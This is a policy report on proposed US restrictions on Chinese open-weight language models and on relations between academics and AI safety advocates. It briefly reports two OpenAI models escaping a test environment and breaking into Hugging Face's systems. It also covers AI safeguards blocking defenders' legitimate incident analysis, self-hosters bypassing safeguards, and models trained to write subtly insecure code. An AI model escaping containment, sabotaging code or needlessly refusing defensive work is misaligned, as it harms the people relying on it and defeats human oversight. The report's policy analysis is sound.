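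Yoav Artzi, an academic who studies language models, criticized all sides. In *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions* (2026), he called the debate "extremely opportunistic" and suspected that participants were deliberately keeping it shallow to avoid inconvenient complications.

Some new evidence also addressed whether restrictions achieve their purpose. Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026) found that Chinese open models had spread widely through scientific research. American companies used them in published studies, but the models rarely appeared in American patents. Chinese developers had also increased their work on open-source language models much more than American developers had. Jin and colleagues suggest that American efforts to contain China may have encouraged this shift. The pattern fits that explanation, but Chinese companies also had commercial reasons to give models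 away, such as winning users abroad.

### Could a ban be enforced?

Much of the legal argument appeared in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security. In *Where the Weight Lies*, Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers (2026) ask what a ban on open-weight models would look like and whether anyone could implement it. A ban could apply to a model's publisher, the sites and cloud companies that host it, or the people who use it.

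Chinese publishers are mostly beyond the US government's reach. The government could order Hugging Face, which operates in the United States, to remove the model files, but that would mainly stop casual users. Khawam argues that export controls can work only at the right chokepoints. Anthropic could obey the June order by switching its models off, an option Moonshot would not have had for K3 after 27 July.

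Rules against users would be easiest to enforce against the people who worry officials least. Universities have compliance offices and federal grants to lose, and their professors name the models they use in published papers, none of which is true of criminal groups. A ban could therefore remove Qwen from American laboratories while hardly hindering attackers.

### Would a ban violate free speech?

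It is unclear whether model weights count as speech under the First Amendment. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) argues that any system for licensing weights should include First Amendment protections either way.

The closest precedent dates from the 1990s, when Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program and export rules required a licence. A federal appeals panel ruled in 1999 that the source code was protected speech and the licensing scheme unconstitutional, but the court later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case. Weights are harder to defend as speech, because programmers read source code to learn how a method works, and nobody can read trillions of numbers that way. A researcher might reply that scientists do study weights, using software, and that publishing them lets other scientists check the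 results.

A Chinese company normally can't claim First Amendment rights against a ban on its models, but Americans who want to receive those models can. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made people ask the post office in writing before it would deliver communist propaganda from abroad. A professor who wanted to use Qwen could rely on that case.

The government would probably cite the Supreme Court's 2025 decision upholding the law that required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or see it banned. Masnick considers the arguments for restricting Chinese AI nearly identical to those used against TikTok. But the court relied mainly on the danger that China could collect Americans' data through the app. A model running on a university's own computers doesn't have to send data to China, so the decision would be a weaker precedent for banning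 downloaded weights than for banning a Chinese chatbot service.

### The security case

The best public evidence about Kimi K3 comes from a joint test by Britain's AI Security Institute and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the American government's testing body. CAISI (2026) reports that K3 was well behind the leading American models at cyberattacks but ahead of GLM-5.2, previously the most capable open-weight model at such attacks.

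| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Best American models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploiting known flaws in the software behind Chrome (score) | 24% | 32% | Significantly higher |
| Tasks in which the model gained full control of the target (out of 41) | Not given | 0 | 20 on average |
| Steps completed in an attack on a simulated company (out of 32) | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

K3 completed the whole simulated attack in one of ten attempts. If that 10% rate is right, an attacker who tried ten times would have about a 65% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.9^10). This overstates the danger in practice, because the simulated company had no active defenders, and a failed attempt on a real network might alert them. Ten attempts are also too few to estimate the rate precisely. But K3's safeguards did not stop any of these attempts, and stronger ones might not have helped, since CAISI notes that people who host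 an open-weight model themselves can bypass its safeguards.

Britain's institute warned of "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse" from the growing cyber skills of open models, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. That risk is a good reason to test such models before publication, but it is a weak argument for stopping American professors from using them afterwards, because attackers elsewhere already have the weights and one more law-abiding user adds very little risk.

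Open models can also help defenders. In July two OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Brookings' *Why open weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* reports that Hugging Face's staff first tried to investigate with Claude Opus and Fable, but the models' safeguards blocked much of the work because they did not distinguish analysing an attack from launching one. The staff then used Nvidia's version of GLM-5.2. A ban would have left them without the model that worked, though this is only one incident, and a closed developer could fix the problem by loosening the safeguards for trusted defenders.

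A ban on use makes more sense against dangers to the user. A Chinese developer might, for instance, train a model to write subtly insecure code or to behave differently on certain subjects. A hospital, a defence contractor, or a university that connects a model to its own systems has reason to care about this. A linguist who runs Qwen on a separate machine to study grammar has very little to fear. Restrictions on particular uses, such as those in the defence bills, fit this danger better than a general ban.

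### Safety, trade and rivalry with China

Other arguments for a ban had little to do with safety. Senator Tom Cotton worried about American companies "increasingly relying on Chinese AI models" and urged the Commerce Department to combat China's strategy of spreading its AI (Office of Senator Tom Cotton, *Cotton to Lutnick*, 2026). Sharma's *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (2026) compares that strategy to Huawei's in telecoms: give the weights away, sell products around them and benefit from the dependency. This geopolitical concern is reasonable and would remain even if every Chinese model were perfectly safe. It is weaker for research than for telephone networks, because a lab can keep a model it has downloaded whatever Beijing decides.

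Money influenced both sides. Companies that sell closed models face price pressure from cheap Chinese models. On the other side, Forlini (2026) points out in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* that Nvidia sells the chips that open models run on, and that companies such as Replit build products on other people's models and want those models to be cheap.

One way to separate the motives is to ask whether a proposal would treat an equally dangerous American model the same way. Amodei's testing proposal would, at least as written. So would the proposal in Just Security, which would require models to pass tests for cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks before entering the American market. The same article calls a rule for Chinese models alone a "smokescreen for protectionism". That is slightly overstated, because the risk of deliberate sabotage depends on who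 made the model. Remler (2026), in *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, argues from a security perspective that neither banning Chinese models nor ignoring their risks would serve American interests.

### What a ban would have cost universities

The harm would have depended on what Washington banned. According to a New York Times report relayed by The Decoder, the White House preferred to ban specific models. A ban on Kimi K3 alone would have affected few labs, since hardly any can run it. It would still have hurt academics who want to know how the most capable models work, because K3 and Alibaba's largest Qwen model were the most powerful models with public weights.

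A ban on Chinese models of every size would have been much worse. Dunivin's adjusted estimate is that, among 2026 papers with no visible link to China, about 9% of those using one model family relied on a Chinese open-weight model. Many more included one in a comparison. Most of those researchers could have switched to Gemma, gpt-oss or Olmo for new projects. Reflection AI, an American start-up, added another option in October with Beam, which has 501 billion parameters. But a doctoral student halfway through a study of Qwen's internal workings would have had to start again with another model. American labs could not have legally rerun earlier experiments on Qwen, although labs in Toronto or Zurich still could. Without an exemption like the one in the FIREWALL Act, Americans would also have been unable to look for hidden flaws in the Chinese models that officials distrusted.

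Researchers at American universities remain free to download models from Moonshot and Z.AI, but even without a ban they may have to wait longer for new ones. The November chip rule limits Chinese companies' access to advanced American chips in data centres abroad. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) describes it as an interim final rule that requires licences for five additional countries. Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses its overseas computing entirely, according to *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026). Z.AI had planned to release GLM-5.5 in November, but American companies' defences against distillation helped to delay it, and the chip rule could push it into 2027.

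## Whether academics and safety advocates moved apart or closer

By the summer of 2026, officials worried about China were a bigger threat to universities' supply of open models than safety advocates were. Some academics and safety advocates had also grown closer, mostly those who study AI policy. Of the best-known professors who opposed SB 1047, only Li seems to have been much involved, through the California working group. Nobody surveyed both groups before and after the bill, so most of the evidence is what a few dozen people chose to write or sign.

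### What surveys show

The largest survey of AI researchers, reported in *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), took place during the fight over SB 1047. Between 20 June and 22 July 2024, 4,260 people responded, 77% of them at universities or research organisations. Of the 3,718 who answered the question "What one thing most worries you about AI?", 3% named existential risk, meaning human extinction or something close to it. More named malicious use (10.6%), incorrect or inappropriate use (9.9%) or misinformation (8.8%).

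Respondents named their main worry, so the 3% may leave out researchers who take the danger of catastrophe seriously but worry more about unemployment. It also excludes worries about deliberate misuse, which the survey counted separately and which SB 1047 was largely about. Another 4.0% named the alignment and control of AI, and 3.9% named the concentration of power in a few hands, two worries that tend to support opposite positions on open weights. According to Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, the 3% was the same in universities and industry.

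The people who replied may not be typical. O'Donovan and colleagues give a response rate of 7.6%, but that counts everyone who started the survey, and the answers they analysed came from about 4% of the people they invited. Tech Brew (2025) points out that the survey also predates reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. At the time, 54% of respondents thought AI had more benefits than risks, and 9% thought the risks were greater.

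AI Impacts, a research group concerned with existential risk, got a more alarming result in 2023 by instead asking 2,778 researchers how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. Half said at least 5%, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, which objects to how the group framed the question. O'Donovan and colleagues also object, because the question treats researchers as if they could predict the future. But they have a point of view too, and present their own 3% as "a corrective" to the safety field's focus on speculative risks. The two results don't conflict, because a researcher can put the chance of extinction at 5% and still worry most about misinformation.

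A much smaller survey compared academics with safety researchers directly. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, describes emailing 1,090 people and getting 111 replies, about two-thirds of them from academics. Respondents rated statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), with these average scores:

| Statement | Academics | Safety researchers |
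|---|---|---|
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 3.95 | 4.71 |
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 3.27 | 1.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 2.93 | 1.29 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 2.29 | 2.14 |

The two groups barely differed on whether safety work is a waste of time. They disagreed about how serious the danger is and how easily people could stop a misbehaving system. The figures for safety researchers are weak evidence, though, because they probably come from only seven people (every average is a multiple of one-seventh), and Field recruited most of the safety researchers through a single fellowship programme.

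Field also found that the least worried respondents knew the least about AI safety concepts. About 70% of the academics had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the theory that AI systems with very different goals would all seek things such as self-preservation. Field concluded that safety researchers should explain their concepts better. That might help, but people who find the danger implausible also have little reason to learn the concepts.

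These surveys contain very little about researchers' views on open weights. UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Visions, values, voices* (2025), the full report on the 2024 survey, lists 13 main findings, none of them about releasing models. O'Donovan and colleagues mention a Pew Research Center survey of 1,013 AI experts, which found that they, like the public, wanted more regulation, but an expert can want more regulation and still oppose limits on open models. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) cites a YouCongress poll in which AI experts were split over banning future open-source models that could help create weapons of mass destruction, but the poll is very weak evidence without a sample size or a method.

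### An argument about evidence

The dispute over SB 1047 continued as an argument about how much evidence a law needs. Five days before the veto, Bommasani, Arora and colleagues (2024) wrote in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* that evidence for any "highly committal policy" should meet "a high evidentiary standard". The 17 academics who signed it included Li and Stoica, who had both opposed the bill, but none of the four professors who had written to Newsom in favour of the bill.

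The 17 called the AI community "heavily fragmented" and placed themselves between those who wanted strong regulation and those who wanted none. They expected much more powerful and risky models in the near future, and wanted a plan, made in advance, for how government would respond to possible discoveries. They also recommended joint research groups to rebuild trust.

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell replied in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) that a high standard of proof can stop governments from obtaining that proof, partly because companies choose what to disclose. They called the 17's milestones "unworkably vague" and accused five of the 17 of not disclosing company ties. They also invited readers to guess which of three quotations came from the AI debate and which from defenders of tobacco and fossil fuels.

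This is the clearest published sign that attitudes hardened, because the three critics, all academics, questioned their colleagues' integrity as well as their reasoning. The two sides disagreed less in practice than the tone suggests, since both wanted developers to be more transparent. The critics wanted governments to require this immediately, while the 17 thought more study was needed on what companies should disclose and to whom.

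By July 2025 the 17, joined by three members of the California working group, had changed their emphasis. They no longer asked for a high evidentiary standard, and they warned that industries such as tobacco had used calls for evidence to justify doing nothing. They also declared their company ties and thanked Bengio for his help, but they still described the AI community as fractured. It is unclear how much the criticism caused these changes, because the working group had also made the comparison with tobacco.

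### Joint work

Casper and Hadfield-Menell later worked with Bommasani, whose statement they had attacked. All three co-wrote the 2026 research agenda on open-weight risks, as did Bengio and Hendrycks. In it, they agree that open weights allow more widespread research and "decentralization of power", which is significant coming from safety advocates. The defenders of open models accepted that enough fine-tuning can undo any model's safeguards and that developers can't centrally monitor the models they publish.

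In April 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor published *AI as Normal Technology*, which argues that AI will change society gradually, as electricity did. The same month, safety advocates Daniel Kokotajlo, Thomas Larsen and Eli Lifland published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates AI research and progress accelerates dramatically. In July, Larsen and Kapoor attended a two-day workshop where participants looked for strong disagreements about the next few years and were surprised to find almost none.

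The five and Nicholas Carlini, an AI researcher who had brought them together, wrote up the result in Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. They agree that nobody has solved the problem of training AI systems to share human values, and that current systems should not control critical infrastructure on their own. They also want independent audits, stronger protection for whistleblowers and a safe harbour for outside researchers. The audits and the safe harbour go further than SB 53.

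Their agreement may not last, because it covers the period before "strong AGI", meaning AI that can do virtually everything as well as the best humans. Kokotajlo, Larsen and Lifland gave median dates for this between 2030 and 2035, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least 50 years. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor discuss why it is hard to find a "middle ground" between the two views.

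The people who worked together had often been on different sides over open models, but they avoided the question of whether to restrict them:

| Joint work | Academics who had defended open models | Safety advocates | Position on restricting weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| *International AI Safety Report*, 2026 | Narayanan, Kapoor, Bommasani | Bengio, Hinton, Russell | Recommends no policy |
| Research agenda on open-weight risks, 2026 | Bommasani, Klyman | Bengio, Hendrycks, Casper | Leaves governance out |
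| *Common Ground* essay, 2025 | Narayanan, Kapoor | Kokotajlo, Larsen, Lifland | Does not discuss it |

Bengio and colleagues state that the *International AI Safety Report* does not necessarily represent the views of any individual who wrote or advised on it. Hendrycks and Stella Biderman of EleutherAI reviewed drafts informally, as did Hugging Face and Meta through the industry review. But Li, LeCun, Ng and Stoica are not among the named writers, senior advisers or informal reviewers. The report is good evidence that researchers with different views can work together, but it offers little evidence about relations with the bill's most prominent opponents.

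Some of the agreement predates the campaign against SB 1047. In May 2024 Basdevant and colleagues, including LeCun, Kapoor and Lambert, wrote that "safety must be a core consideration" in any discussion of openness. Like Ng, they added that safety also depends on how people deploy a model. Safety advocates could accept both statements and still want to test models before release.

### What participants said afterwards

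Nobody prominent in the SB 1047 dispute seems to have publicly announced changing their mind about the bill. Wiener does not appear to have published an account of how the fight affected his relations with academics. Later statements from both sides are mostly about policy, so they give only indirect evidence of how much the two sides trust each other.

Li still sounded sceptical in February 2025. Kowatek's *AI pioneer Fei-Fei Li says AI policy must be based on 'science'* (2025) reports that she wanted policy to rest on "science, not science fiction" and to avoid "far-fetched scenarios". But four months later, the California working group she co-led accepted that governments can act on some dangers before they cause harm.

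In March 2025 Hendrycks, whose organisation had co-sponsored the bill, took a position that many academics could partly accept. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), which he co-wrote, says that publishing weights has "clear benefits" and can even help safety research. It says developers should weigh costs and benefits before each release, and that publishing a model that could create weapons of mass destruction would be irresponsible. Few of the bill's opponents would defend publishing such a model, but they would ask how anyone knows that a particular model is that dangerous, which was also the disagreement in 2024. The paper also warns against an "ideological commitment" to publishing weights, which suggests that Hendrycks still thought some defenders of openness were dogmatic.

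All this first-hand evidence is anecdotal, and it comes from too few people to represent academics or safety advocates in general.

### Other explanations

Open-weight models became much more capable after 2024, which gave both sides more reason to want testing. According to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), gpt-oss-120b scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model on practical biological knowledge in the company's August 2025 tests. Open-weight models from DeepSeek and Moonshot AI did about as well. An academic who had asked for evidence in 2024 could reasonably have become more cautious after seeing these results, without coming to trust safety advocates.

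Concern about the pace of progress also spread well beyond safety organisations. *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) describes a letter of 28 July 2026 in which 1,324 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support international work on ways to deliberately pace the automation of AI development. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed it, and OpenAI itself signed that summer's company letter defending open weights. Evidently, people can want to slow the most advanced research and still want open models.

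Politics is a better explanation than more capable models for why safety advocates settled for weaker laws, because greater danger should have made them ask for stronger ones. Newsom had vetoed the strict bill, and President Trump had revoked Biden's reporting rules, so state disclosure laws were probably the most that advocates could get. If so, they were compromising with governors and companies more than with professors.

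Chinese competition probably brought academics and safety advocates closer in some ways and pushed them apart in others. After DeepSeek published R1, the case for stopping only American developers from publishing weights was weaker, because such a rule would have prevented less harm. In 2026 Anthropic's chief executive opposed a general ban, as did many defenders of open models, though for different reasons. But people who feared dangerous open-weight models now had more of them to worry about, and American states could hardly regulate the developers.

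Academics have also had less to oppose since 2024, because no state has enacted anything as strict as SB 1047. That alone may explain the quieter relations. California legislators could soon turn the Government Operations Agency's proposals for compulsory testing and emergency shutdowns into a bill that covers open weights. The professors' response to such a bill would be stronger evidence of whether the two groups have moved closer than the papers they have signed with safety advocates.
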